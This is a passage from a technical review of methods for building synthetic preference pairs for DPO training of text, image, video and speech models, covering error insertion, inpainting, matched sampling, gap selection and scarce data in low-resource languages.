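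The main drawback for a group with little money is that the method needs a good answer to start from. Jiang and colleagues took theirs from the training sets of the question and mathematics datasets, and from an existing judged dataset for chat. The editor is less of an obstacle, since the three results fell only to 64.6%, 49.4% and 21.8% when Llama 3 70B, which anyone can download, made the repairs instead of GPT-4.

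### Adding errors to correct solutions

Damage is easier to specify in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct step wrong. *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (2024) uses this in a method called RISE. The model solves a problem several times, and a program compares the final answers with the known one to find a correct solution and an incorrect one. The same model then inserts a small error into a few tokens of each step in the correct solution. For example, it might change "12 × 15 = 180" to "12 × 15 = 170". Each correct step and its damaged version form a preference pair.

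Neither step in such a pair comes from a stronger model. The correct step is the model's own work, so it is more typical of its output than a revision by GPT-4 would be. The damaged step has the weakness that Jiang and colleagues identified: a model asked for an error may write one it would not make by accident. RISE offsets this by also training on the original pairs of complete solutions, in which the rejected solution is a genuine failed attempt. The solutions in those pairs differ in many ways, so they do not isolate the error as the edited steps do.

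The known answer shows that the original solution reached the right result, but not that an edited step is wrong. If the model rewrites $3(x+2)$ as $3x+6$, the step is still correct, and the pair would teach the policy to avoid valid algebra.

### Spoiling a hand or a face

Image generators often draw people with extra fingers, fused hands or distorted faces. *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes ASAP, which builds preference pairs that differ mainly in anatomy.

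The chosen images are synthetic. A program extracts a skeleton (the positions of the joints and the connections between them) from an existing picture of a person, and a model writes a detailed caption. The image generator FLUX then draws a new picture from the skeleton and the caption, and people discard any picture with implausible anatomy.

ASAP then spoils each picture in one of two ways:

- **Inpainting.** A program outlines a region such as a hand. An inpainting model, which redraws part of a picture to match its surroundings, fills the region according to an instruction that asks for a specific error.
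- **Altering the skeleton.** A program changes some joints or the connections between them, and FLUX redraws the picture from the altered skeleton and the same caption.

Both methods also record the type of error and a mask, a map of the affected area.

These steps produced about 25,000 candidate pairs. A panel of 11 people screened them and kept a pair only if the chosen picture looked good and anatomically plausible, the rejected one had an obvious anatomical error, and nothing else had noticeably changed. Only 10,652 pairs (42.6%) passed, so the steps did not reliably produce the intended difference without other changes. ASAP replaces preference judgements with simpler checks for visible faults, but the checks still take a lot of human work. At ten seconds a pair, checking every pair once would take about 70 hours.

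In the pairs that passed, the edits changed little outside the masks. Structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical images, averaged 0.98 outside the masks and 0.53 inside them.

Li and colleagues compared these pairs with three alternatives, using ordinary DPO, the same prompts and the same number of pairs each time. The results are anatomical error rates, meaning the share of pictures in which Gemini 3 Pro found at least one serious error. SDXL is an older image generator.

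| Training pairs | FLUX | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 0.873 |
| Two independent images, ranked by a reward model | 0.415 | 0.823 |
| Best and worst of a larger set, chosen by a reward model | 0.371 | 0.804 |
| Real photographs and edited versions | 0.356 | 0.783 |
| Synthetic images and edited versions | 0.293 | 0.775 |

For FLUX, ranking independent images had almost no effect, while the edited synthetic images cut the error rate by about 30%. The differences between kinds of pair were much smaller for SDXL, where every kind produced most of the improvement.

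The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from keeping the rest of the picture fixed. The reward model ranked pictures on general appeal, so its labels may have had little to do with anatomy, even when one picture had an obvious extra finger. A better test would use independent pictures that people ranked on anatomy alone. The experiments also don't show how much of the gain depends on the human screening.

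The last two rows make a closer comparison, because both use edited images. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of synthetic images to the fact that they more closely match what the generator produces. Texture may be another reason. In an edited photograph, the spoiled hand is also the part that a model drew, so the label could reflect photographic texture as well as anatomy. That difference is smaller when both pictures are synthetic.

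### Limiting the damage to the rest of the picture

The improvement in anatomy had a cost. HPSv3, an automatic metric trained to predict which pictures people will prefer, fell from 10.307 to 9.680 for FLUX after ordinary DPO on the edited synthetic pairs. Li and colleagues therefore changed the loss in two ways. They gave more weight to errors inside the mask $M$, and they gave the margin a finite target $\tau$, as IPO does. In the notation for flow-matching models, the weighted change in error is

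$$\Delta_M(y) = \big\| \sqrt{1+\alpha M} \odot \big(v_\theta - (y-\epsilon)\big) \big\|^2 - \big\| \sqrt{1+\alpha M} \odot \big(v_{\text{ref}} - (y-\epsilon)\big) \big\|^2$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASAP}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big( \Delta_M(y_l) - \Delta_M(y_w) - \tau \big)^2$$

where $\Delta_M$ is averaged over noise and time. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication point by point. The mask equals 1 in the spoiled region and 0 elsewhere, and $\alpha$ is 10, so a squared error in the hand counts 11 times as much as one in the background. The target for FLUX is $\tau = 0.01$. The table shows what each change contributed.

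| Training of FLUX | Anatomical error rate | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 10.307 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.293 | 9.680 |
| DPO with region weighting | 0.283 | 9.717 |
| Finite target without region weighting | 0.337 | 10.355 |
| Region weighting and finite target | 0.289 | 10.360 |

The finite target restored overall quality, but on its own it lost about a third of the improvement in anatomy. Adding region weighting recovered the lost improvement. Region weighting without the target did little for quality, which suggests that the main problem was that constructed labels let the margin grow without limit. Choosing a larger $\beta$ or stopping earlier also preserved quality, but anatomy was worse.

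The target still needs tuning. A target of 0.001 or less stopped training before the hands had improved enough. At 0.1 or more, the HPSv3 score fell substantially with little further benefit to anatomy.

Human raters also found anatomical errors in fewer pictures after training with the full method. For FLUX, the rate was 45.2% before training and 26.8% afterwards. For SDXL, it was 97.5% before and 85.7% afterwards. Li and colleagues note that the method needs a generator that can already draw reasonably plausible bodies. On 1,250 descriptions from a separate public dataset, FLUX's error rate, as measured with Gemini, fell from 22.3% to 17.6%, which indicates that the improvement was not limited to their own test prompts.

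### Real photographs as the chosen images

Photographs are useful as chosen images because nobody has to check them for anatomical errors such as six-fingered hands. In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) used them to build RealAlign, a method for improving overall image quality rather than anatomy. They took professional photographs, used a program to find the most eye-catching region of each, and redrew that region with the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Because this model is fairly weak, the redrawn region usually looks worse or matches the caption less well, while the rest of the photograph stays largely the same.

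Only 512 pairs were kept, chosen because their original photographs had high PickScores. PickScore, like HPSv3, is a metric that predicts people's preferences. Before DPO, the generator went through a warm-up stage that taught it to assign higher probability to the photographs than to its own pictures. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, including those for a model trained by DPO on 851,000 human-labelled pairs.

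| Training | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.65 | 5.98 |
| DPO on 512 edited pairs, no warm-up | 20.74 | 6.11 |
| Warm-up only | 20.87 | 6.83 |
| Warm-up, then DPO on 512 edited pairs | 21.04 | 7.33 |
| Warm-up, then DPO with entirely new images as rejected | 21.05 | 7.09 |
| DPO on 851,000 human-labelled pairs | 21.03 | 6.80 |

Using 512 photographs and no preference labels, RealAlign matched or beat training on a dataset more than 1,600 times as large. Doubling the number of pairs from 256 to 512 helped, but adding more helped little. Participants in a small study of 18 people also preferred the pictures of a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, after the same training.

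The edited pairs account for only part of the improvement. Without the warm-up, they raised the HPSv3 score by just 0.13. Chen and colleagues think photographs are too unlike the generator's own pictures for DPO to make good use of them at first. The metrics may also be biased towards the method, because the photographs come from a dataset released with HPSv3 and were selected partly using PickScore.

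Keeping the rest of the picture fixed also mattered less in RealAlign than in ASAP. In one experiment, the rejected image was a completely new picture that Stable Diffusion generated from the photograph's caption. PickScore was no lower, although HPSv3 rose by only 0.26 over the warm-up, compared with 0.50 for edited photographs. Keeping the rest fixed probably mattered less because RealAlign has no narrow target attribute. When the aim is better pictures in general, a difference in lighting or composition between a good photograph and a poor synthetic picture is useful information, whereas it would be a confound if the aim were the right number of fingers.

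Chen and colleagues also applied their method to popular synthetic images from Civitai, an image-sharing site. The HPSv3 score rose to 8.67, compared with 7.33 for photographs. As in ASAP, chosen images closer to the generator's usual output worked better. But the votes and clicks that made those images popular are a form of human preference, so this version relied indirectly on human judgement.

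### Letting the model make its own mistakes in video

Asking a model for a specific error can produce an unnatural one. In *Mind the Generative Details*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this by having the model redraw part of a real video without asking it to make anything worse. Their method, LocalDPO, relies on the redrawn part showing the model's ordinary weaknesses, such as flickering objects and blurred detail.

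A program first draws a random closed shape on the opening frame, then moves and rotates it through the later frames to form a mask. The model adds a chosen amount of noise to the whole video and removes it step by step. After each step, the program keeps the model's version inside the mask and puts back the original outside it:

$$z_{t-1} = M \odot \hat{z}_{t-1} + (1-M) \odot z^{\text{orig}}_{t-1}$$

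Here $\hat{z}_{t-1}$ is the model's partly denoised video and $z^{\text{orig}}_{t-1}$ is the original video with the same amount of noise added. Both are in the compressed form the model works in. Matching the noise levels lets the model blend the redrawn region with its surroundings.

The real video is the chosen output, and the partly redrawn one is the rejected output. Since the redrawn region comes from the model being trained, its faults are typical of that model. The method also needs only one generated video per prompt, whereas ranking needs at least two, plus a rater or judge to compare them.

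The loss measures denoising error only within the mask and weights videos redrawn from more noise, which usually differ more from the original, up to twice as heavily. Huang and colleagues report that their method gives better visual quality, smoother motion and higher preference scores than other training methods on the video generators Wan2.1 and CogVideoX.

The label depends on the assumption that a redrawn region is always worse than the real one. This is reasonable for a hand or a moving crowd, which are hard to generate, but doubtful for a patch of clear sky, and it will become less reliable as generators improve. The masks are also random, so the developer cannot control which faults appear. LocalDPO therefore suits general improvement in detail better than a specific target such as lip movements.

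### Two versions in one picture

An image generator that can draw two nearly identical scenes side by side can produce both members of a pair at once. *Di3PO* (Reddy, Malhi and colleagues, 2026) used this to teach image generators to spell. A program changed about 20% of the letters in a word, turning "TASTE" into "TASTN", for instance. Google's Imagen 3 then drew a picture with two panels, one showing the correct word and the other the misspelling, on backgrounds that were meant to be the same. A program then cut the picture in half to separate the two images.

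Drawing both panels together has a similar effect to editing, because the model can refer to one panel while drawing the other, although strictly it isn't editing, since neither panel exists first. Gemini 2.5 checked that the backgrounds matched and that the words differed slightly. If DPO adds the same noise to both panels, the contributions of the shared background nearly cancel, so the update depends mostly on the letters.

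Reddy and colleagues trained SDXL on 300 such pairs and tested it on 2,000 new prompts. They ran a text recogniser on each picture and calculated the word error rate.

| Training of SDXL | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 72.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen images only | 72.1 |
| DPO on pairs with different backgrounds | 74.5 |
| DPO on pairs with matching backgrounds | 64.6 |

This is more direct evidence for controlled variation than the ASAP comparison, because both DPO datasets contrast correct words with misspelt ones. Training made the spelling slightly worse when the backgrounds also differed, but 300 pairs with matching backgrounds were enough to lower the error rate by almost 8 points. The newer generator SD3 improved by a similar amount, from 67.6% to 57.6%. Both models still got more than half of the words wrong.

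The position of the panels may be a confound. Reddy and colleagues describe the left panel as the one with the correct word. If Imagen 3 tends to draw the second panel less carefully, every rejected image will share that fault. Swapping the sides at random would prevent this.

The method also needs a generator that can keep two panels consistent, which SDXL cannot do. Imagen 3 therefore made all the training images, including the misspelt ones. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the misspellings should resemble the trained model's own mistakes. SDXL tends to repeat or omit letters, so "TASSTE" or "TATE" would probably be a better rejected example than "TASTN". A developer could generate a few hundred pictures with SDXL and copy the most common misspellings.

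## Sampling many outputs and selecting matched pairs

A synthesiser that pronounces "bass" correctly only some of the time can produce both halves of a preference pair. A developer can run it 20 times on the same script, measure the pronunciation, pace, loudness and voice of each recording, and keep two that differ in pronunciation but match on the rest. The developer needs measuring tools but doesn't have to edit the audio or alter the script. Both recordings are typical of the model, and the rejected one contains a mistake that the model really makes.

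Matching requires many samples. Suppose 10 of the 20 recordings are correct, which gives 100 possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect recording. If a quarter of these pairs match on pace, a quarter on loudness and a quarter on voice, all independently, only one or two pairs on average match on all three. With five recordings there are at most six possible pairs, and fewer than one script in ten yields a full match. The model must also sometimes get the word right. If it does so once in 100 attempts, a set of 20 recordings has only an 18% chance of including a correct one.

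The label is less reliable than a constructed label because it comes from a metric or a judge. The pairs are also not matched on properties that nobody measures. Published methods rarely match pairs closely and mostly just discard the worst mismatches.

### Two judges and one criterion

*Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPS, a method that selects pairs of text answers based on a written criterion, such as "cite primary sources". A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, writes questions for which the criterion might matter, ten for each general or legal criterion. Several models then answer each question at different levels of randomness, giving 20 answers per question.

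DeepSeek-V3.2 also acts as two judges. The first is given the criterion and rates how well the answer meets it, from 1 to 10. The second is not given the criterion and rates only the answer's overall quality. Each judge scores every answer three times, and CAPS uses the median, which is the criterion score for the first judge and the blind score for the second.

CAPS first tests whether the criterion matters for the question at all. Answers with a criterion score above 7 form one group and answers below 7 the other, with at least two answers in each. The test compares the groups' blind scores using Cohen's $d$, a standard measure of effect size:

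$$d = \frac{\bar{s}_{+} - \bar{s}_{-}}{s_p}$$

where $\bar{s}_{+}$ and $\bar{s}_{-}$ are the average blind scores of the answers that meet and violate the criterion, and $s_p$ is the typical spread within a group. If the blind scores are 9, 8 and 7 in one group and 8, 7 and 6 in the other, the averages differ by 1, the spread is 1, and $d$ is 1.

CAPS keeps the question only if $d$ lies between 0.5 and 2. A low value usually means the criterion is irrelevant, such as asking for legal sources in a poem. It can also mean the scores vary too much within each group to show an effect. A high value may indicate a trivial difference, such as answers in the wrong language. It can also result from coarse scoring. If one group's three scores are all 7 and the other's are all 6, there is no spread within either group and $d$ is infinite.

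The next step examines individual pairs. Write $\Delta_A$ for the difference in criterion score between the two answers and $\Delta_B$ for the difference in blind score. The attribution ratio is

$$\text{AR} = \frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B)}$$

Suppose the question is about a treaty. One answer quotes the treaty and scores 8 on the criterion and 8 in blind scoring. A second relies on a textbook and scores 4 and 6. The gaps are 4 and 2, so the ratio is 4/4 = 1. A third answer mentions the treaty in passing but leaves half the question unanswered, and scores 6 and 4. Its gaps from the first answer are 2 and 4, so the ratio is 2/4 = 0.5. CAPS requires a ratio of at least 0.6, so it keeps the first pair and discards the second, in which most of the difference in quality comes from something other than the criterion.

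The chosen answer must also score at least 6 in blind grading, and the two answers' blind scores must differ by 1 to 5 points. No answer may appear in more than two pairs.

The ratio can miss differences in length, tone or clarity, because CAPS never measures them separately. In the first pair, the two-point gap in blind score could come entirely from clearer writing, and the ratio would still be 1. CAPS then ranks the remaining pairs by $\text{AR} \times \Delta_B$, which equals the smaller of the two gaps. A pair with gaps of 4 and 5 therefore ranks above a pair with gaps of 4 and 2, although more of its difference may be unrelated to the criterion. CAPS removes pairs that some other quality dominates, which is a looser form of control than matching.

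In one of the legal pairs, the criterion score separates the two answers more than the blind score does. A gallery lends money to a painter's unregistered studio, which cannot repay it, and both answers correctly say that the painter is personally liable. The chosen answer cites the article of China's Civil Code that makes the founder liable, while the rejected one applies a rule meant for registered companies. The blind scores are 9 and 7, but the criterion scores are 9 and 5.

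### What the selected pairs achieved

Wang, Lu and colleagues trained two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 with ordinary DPO. They used 20,000 CAPS pairs for the general tests. For the legal tests, they used 6,158 pairs built from provisions in six Chinese statutes. The comparison models trained on 35,000 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3. IFBench checks whether a model follows precise instructions, and PLawBench and MSLR test legal reasoning.

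| Training | IFBench | AlpacaEval | Creative Writing | PLawBench | MSLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, none | 25.67 | 57.00 | 59.00 | 41.29 | 55.58 |
| Qwen3 8B, HelpSteer3 | 32.33 | 66.51 | 58.96 | 44.94 | 45.03 |
| Qwen3 8B, CAPS | 35.00 | 68.59 | 74.53 | 47.89 | 61.62 |
| Qwen3 14B, none | 27.67 | 63.23 | 70.42 | 46.31 | 60.37 |
| Qwen3 14B, HelpSteer3 | 34.67 | 71.23 | 68.13 | 49.44 | 47.66 |
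| Qwen3 14B, CAPS | 38.33 | 72.49 | 79.66 | 51.25 | 65.77 |

CAPS did better than the human-labelled pairs on every test in the table, with fewer pairs. But a program had extracted the general criteria from HelpSteer3's 35,000 labelled pairs, so the 20,000 CAPS pairs depend indirectly on the human judgements they outperformed. The advantage was smaller in a closer comparison, which used criteria from only 5,000 HelpSteer3 pairs. There, 3,000 CAPS pairs matched those 5,000 human-labelled pairs on IFBench, at 30.33. With 6,500 CAPS pairs the score was 32.33, against 31.33 for 10,000 human-labelled pairs, and adding more CAPS pairs brought no further gain.

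The legal results are better evidence for a group without raters, because the criteria were public statutes and nobody supplied preference labels. HelpSteer3 pairs raised PLawBench scores but lowered MSLR scores by more than 10 points, whereas CAPS raised both.

Removing parts of the selection process one after another lowered the 8B model's scores:

| Selection | IFBench | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|
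| Full CAPS | 35.00 | 47.89 |
| Random choice among pairs that pass the ratio test | 33.00 | 46.95 |
| No ratio test | 31.33 | 46.65 |
| No ratio test and no effect-size test | 28.67 | 46.21 |
| Random pairs from the same answers | 29.67 | 33.39 |

On IFBench, the two tests and the ranking account for most of the improvement over the untrained model's score of 25.67. On PLawBench, nearly three quarters of the gain remains without them, and most of the gain seems to come from separating answers that apply the right provision from answers that don't. Random pairs made the model much worse at law, probably because many of them had the legally wrong answer marked as the preferred one.

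These differences come from single training runs. The IFBench scores move in steps of a third of a point, which implies about 300 test prompts, so a 2-point drop is about six prompts. Chance is unlikely to explain the steady decline across both tests, but it could explain any single drop.

The use of one model for both scores is harder to dismiss. If DeepSeek-V3.2 gives higher scores to answers with headings, headings could raise the criterion score and the blind score together, and the ratio would stay at 1. Wang and colleagues replaced the blind judge with three other models on 50 pairs. The ratios ranked the pairs similarly, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.84, and the preference reversed in 2% to 8% of cases. This makes a bias specific to DeepSeek less of a concern, but different language models can share a bias.

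Selection on this scale is also expensive. A medical version of CAPS generated 896,320 answers and used 5.4 million judge calls to produce about 2,000 pairs. The estimated cost was $1,600 to $1,900, or 80 to 95 cents a pair, which is about what some developers pay for a human label. Training on these pairs raised the 8B model's score on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, from 41.53 to 45.30, about the same as the 45.19 it reached after training on 35,000 HelpSteer3 pairs.

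### Selecting recordings for emphasis

Speech offers more direct measurements than text. In *EMPDPO*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a synthesiser to stress a particular word, as in "She *called* today", meaning that she didn't send a message. They first fine-tuned it on real speech in which an existing emphasis detector had marked the stressed words. The synthesiser then made eight recordings of each new script, five with a word marked for stress and three with no word marked.

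The detector gives every word in a recording a score for emphasis. With one marked word, the score of a recording is

$$g = \delta + 0.3\,\rho$$

where $\delta$ is the rise in the marked word's emphasis over its average in the three unmarked recordings, and $\rho$ is the fraction of the other words that score below it. If "called" scores 0.55 in a marked recording and 0.20 on average in the unmarked ones, $\delta$ is 0.35. If "She" and "today" both score lower than "called", $\rho$ is 1 and $g$ is 0.65. The second term discourages recordings that simply make the whole sentence louder. The recording with the highest $g$ becomes the chosen output and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected output.

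Both recordings also have to pass limits on transcription errors, predicted sound quality, similarity to the target voice, and clipping, a form of distortion. These limits apply to each recording separately, so a pair could contain a clean recording and a poor one. The minimum for sound quality, for example, is 2.0 on a five-point scale, although the synthesiser's recordings average about 4.4. If sound quality is unrelated to emphasis, such differences average out over the 5,171 pairs in six languages.

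The limits don't cover loudness, and it probably doesn't average out, because speakers often stress a word by saying it louder. DPO alone made the synthesiser unintelligible, so Chen and colleagues stabilised it by adding ordinary training on a second set of recordings. When this second set consisted of the chosen recordings from the pairs, the output became 5.7 decibels louder and predicted quality fell from 4.42 to 3.74. When it consisted of real speech, loudness stayed the same and predicted quality fell only to 4.34.

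The average rise in emphasis measured by the detector nearly doubled, from 0.069 after fine-tuning to 0.136 after DPO. The same detector had selected the pairs, but 364 native listeners also rated emphasis higher after DPO, at 3.56 on a five-point scale compared with 3.15 before. Their naturalness ratings were 3.52 before DPO and 3.47 after.

For an image editor, *VIBE* (2026) describes a different rule that keeps a pair only if the chosen picture scores higher on each of two criteria. This avoids rewarding a picture that looks attractive but ignores the user's instruction. Because both attributes differ within each pair, the rule suits a developer who wants to improve both and doesn't need to separate their effects.

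### When the missing sound is a poor mistake

Selection can also yield more useful errors than deliberate changes do. *Preference Optimization for Non-Verbal Vocalization Synthesis* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of building pairs for a Mandarin synthesiser that must produce laughs, coughs, sighs and similar sounds where the script calls for them. They used a speech recogniser that transcribes these sounds as tags, so a missing or wrong laugh counts as an error, just as a wrong syllable does.

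The synthesiser generated eight outputs for each script. The simplest method chose the output with the fewest errors and rejected the one with the most. Other methods used a real recording as the chosen output, or synthetic speech without the sounds as the rejected output. The table gives error rates for DPO alone and for DPO combined with ordinary fine-tuning. Before this training, the synthesiser's error rates were 32.78% for sounds and 2.74% for words.

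| Chosen output | Rejected output | Sounds, DPO (%) | Words, DPO (%) | Sounds, with fine-tuning (%) | Words, with fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recording | Worst synthetic | 104.89 | 93.20 | 39.33 | 8.66 |
| Real or best synthetic, whichever has fewer errors | Worst synthetic | 75.22 | 64.99 | 33.22 | 7.00 |
| Best synthetic | Synthetic without the sounds | 52.89 | 22.23 | 25.56 | 3.12 |
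| Best synthetic | Worst synthetic | 21.33 | 2.09 | 23.00 | 2.52 |

(An error rate can exceed 100% because unwanted extra sounds count as errors.)

Leaving out the laugh worked less well than choosing the worst of eight ordinary recordings, even though it seems like an ideal one-attribute change. Li and colleagues explain that the synthesiser rarely omits a sound, so these pairs train it to avoid a mistake it hardly ever makes. With fine-tuning added, the pairs still reduced sound errors from 32.78% to 25.56%. Pairs with real recordings did worst, perhaps because real and synthetic speech differ in many properties besides the laugh.

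The results for DPO alone also reflect unstable training. Even with the best pairs, a second pass through the data raised the word error rate from 2.09% to 30.83%. The columns with fine-tuning therefore compare the pairs more fairly, and they show a much smaller gap between omission and ordinary errors.

The metric used to select the pairs determined what training optimised. When an ordinary recogniser that ignores laughs selected them, sound errors fell only to 25.78%. Counting each sound as heavily as ten syllables reduced sound errors to 18.11%, though word errors were slightly higher, at 2.52%.

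The improvement was smaller in listeners' judgments than in the metrics. Eleven volunteers compared two versions of the model on scripts with several sounds. The first was trained on both the error rate and a predicted quality score, and the second received only extra fine-tuning. The volunteers judged the first version's sounds more accurate 17.4% of the time and the second's 14.0% of the time, and called the rest ties. They found neither version more natural overall.

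### Giving two recordings the same voice

Sometimes the chosen recording has to come from another synthesiser, because the model being trained cannot yet do what the developer wants. The two recordings then usually differ in voice as well. To address this, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech*, used voice conversion, which changes who seems to be speaking and is meant to keep the words and delivery.

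The aim was for Qwen3-TTS, which imitates a speaker from a short sample, to read sad or excited sentences with fitting emotion even when the sample is flat. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS read each sentence expressively, and a converter changed the recording to a target speaker's voice. Qwen3-TTS read the same sentence, imitating the same voice. The converted recording became the chosen one in the pair if Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed that its delivery suited the text better. Filters removed pairs with too many word errors, poor sound quality or too little resemblance to the target speaker.

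After conversion, the two sides of each pair therefore have the same words and approximately the same voice, but differ in intonation, rhythm and emotion. The source of the sound also differs. Only the chosen recording has passed through the converter, so any distortion or loss of likeness from conversion always appears in that recording.

The results fit that concern. After DPO on 20,000 such pairs with 500 speakers, the score for emotional delivery rose from 18.5 to 66.8, and from 4.9 to 50.3 for speakers outside the training set. But in English, measured similarity to the target voice fell from 0.72 to 0.55, and predicted sound quality fell from 3.35 to 3.09. Listeners also rated the voices as slightly less similar, at 3.80 instead of 4.00. The converter may not be the cause, since more expressive speech may be harder to recognise as the same person. Converting the Qwen3-TTS recording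 as well, perhaps to the voice it already imitates, would give both recordings similar distortions and help show whether the converter caused these declines.

Using more speakers helped what the model learned carry over to new voices. Increasing the number of speakers from 100 to 500, while keeping the number of pairs at 20,000, improved five of six test scores, including emotion, which rose from 86.9 to 89.8. However, that test used a single familiar speaker. The much larger gain on unfamiliar speakers came from a comparison with a 30-speaker dataset that also differed in size and construction.

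### Making images match

Sampling alone rarely produces matched pictures, because two pictures from the same prompt usually start from different noise and come out with different backgrounds, poses and lighting. Reddy and colleagues point out that automatic labelling with reward models makes pairs cheaper but does not solve this problem.

*D-Fusion* (Hu, Zhang and Kuang, 2025) samples several pictures for a prompt such as "a monkey eating a sandwich" and scores them with CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture fits a text. Suppose one picture shows both the monkey and the sandwich, and another shows only a monkey. To build a matched pair, the method keeps the second as the rejected picture and makes a new version of it that includes the sandwich.

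The new picture starts from the same random noise as the rejected one, so it tends to have the same composition. At each denoising step, the program finds the region where the well-matched picture shows the objects in the prompt. It then changes the generator's self-attention, the part of the network through which each area of a picture draws information from the others. Self-attention stores this information in two sets of numbers, called keys $K$ and values $V$. Inside the region they come from the well-matched picture, and elsewhere from the new one:

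$$K_{\text{new}} = M \odot K_{\text{good}} + (1-M) \odot K, \qquad V_{\text{new}} = M \odot V_{\text{good}} + (1-M) \odot V$$

where $M$ is the mask for that region. The result borrows the sandwich from one picture and the setting from the other.

Hu, Zhang and Kuang argue that ordinary editing wouldn't work for building preference pairs, because an edited picture has no record of the denoising steps that led to it. This objection holds for their version of DPO, which compares the probabilities of individual steps. But the Diffusion-DPO loss needs only the finished pictures, and ASAP trained successfully on edited ones.

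They trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 40 prompts of each of three types and tested it on 40 new ones. The table shows the average CLIP scores on the new prompts.

| Training | Activities | Colours and materials | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3725 | 0.3396 | 0.3213 |
| DPO on ordinary pairs | 0.3733 | 0.3407 | 0.3230 |
| DPO on matched pairs | 0.3758 | 0.3446 | 0.3276 |

The matched pairs gave about four times the gain of ordinary ones, but both gains were tiny, at most 2% of the original score. CLIP scores were also used to select the training pictures, so measuring the gains with CLIP favours the trained models. In a separate comparison, 22 people preferred the pictures from the model trained on matched pairs for all three types of prompt.

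### How large should the gap be?

A developer with many outputs must also decide how far apart in quality the chosen and rejected ones should be. Pairing the best with the worst gives the clearest label, but Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that this worked less well with many samples. They had Llama 3 8B Instruct answer each prompt up to 400 times, scored the answers with a reward model, and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 45.23% with 5 samples per prompt to 46.88% with 20, then fell to 42.98% with 60 and 42.01% with 400.

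To find the cause, they kept the best of 400 answers as the chosen one and varied the rejected answer. They described its position by the average score for the prompt, $\mu$, and the standard deviation, $\sigma$:

| Rejected answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.01 |
| $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 49.09 |
| $\mu - \sigma$ | 48.27 |
| $\mu$ | 48.21 |
| $\mu + \sigma$ | 42.32 |
| $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 28.42 |

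Xiao and colleagues recommend taking the rejected answer at $\mu - 2\sigma$, but any point from there up to the average worked almost as well. The method failed at the extremes. When the rejected answer was nearly as good as the chosen one, the training loss barely fell, which suggests that the model could not tell them apart. When the rejected answer was the very worst one, the loss fell furthest but the model did less well.

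They explain the second failure by the size of the reward gap. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 5 answers are about 2.3 standard deviations apart on average, and the best and worst of 400 about 5.9. They argue that DPO can learn little from such a large gap. This explanation is incomplete, because the DPO loss contains only the probabilities of the two answers, not the reward model's scores. A simpler possibility is that the worst of 400 answers often has a rare fault, such as breaking off or repeating itself, so the model learns to avoid something it almost never does.

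Their recipe takes the best of all the samples as the chosen answer and the worst of a random five as the rejected one. With this recipe, results improved steadily up to 200 samples for most of the models they tested. This fits the argument in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) that the quality of the chosen answers matters most, and that a wide gap between chosen and rejected answers helps mainly because it tends to come with a better chosen answer.

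The best gap also depends on the data. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) varied the minimum difference in rating from 1 to 5 points, and the win rate changed by at most 2.4 points, although the number of pairs also changed. *ξ-DPO* (2026) reports that datasets with narrow and wide spreads of reward gaps need different target margins, and that setting the margin too high on a dataset with a narrow spread led to repetitive text.

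A gap in quality is also different from a gap in probability. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) favours pairs that a DPO-trained model can barely separate, because these receive the most weight in the loss. But Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* that near misses can make weak rejected outputs. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write programs, always using the same correct programs as the chosen outputs and only incorrect programs as the rejected ones. When the rejected programs came from a model of the same size, 59.73% of the trained model's answers passed the tests. When they came from a 1-billion-parameter model, 63.28% passed.

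Cai and colleagues illustrate the difference with the task of finding the largest number in a list. A program that returns the smallest number gets the central idea wrong. A program that returns the largest number but never anything below zero has the right idea and fails only when every number is negative, so DPO has less to contrast. The first program may be more useful for improving general programming skill. But if a developer's model makes the same mistake with negative numbers, the second program isolates the target attribute, while the first would train the model on something it already does correctly.

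## Low-resource languages

Ranking a synthesiser's recordings or a chatbot's answers requires a judge or metric that works in the language. Both are usually models trained mostly on English and a few other high-resource languages, so they are weaker substitutes for raters when a developer wants preference pairs in Hausa or Swahili. The developer also has few raters to hire in these languages.

### How little preference data there is

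French is widely spoken, yet it makes up only 1.5% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The French government therefore set up a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026, all from unpaid volunteers, recruited partly through schools, universities and a national digital skills programme. About 89% of the data is in French, and the site collected little in most other languages. It received 234 prompts in Portuguese, fewer than in Latin. Developers can't train on all of the data because many of the models' licences allow only analysis and evaluation.

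Collections for other languages are much smaller. *IndoPref* (2025) contains human preferences on answers to 522 prompts, all written by fluent speakers of Indonesian. More than 200 million people speak Hausa, but Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues had to translate English data to build one of the first Hausa preference datasets about safety (*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, 2026).

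### Where judges become unreliable

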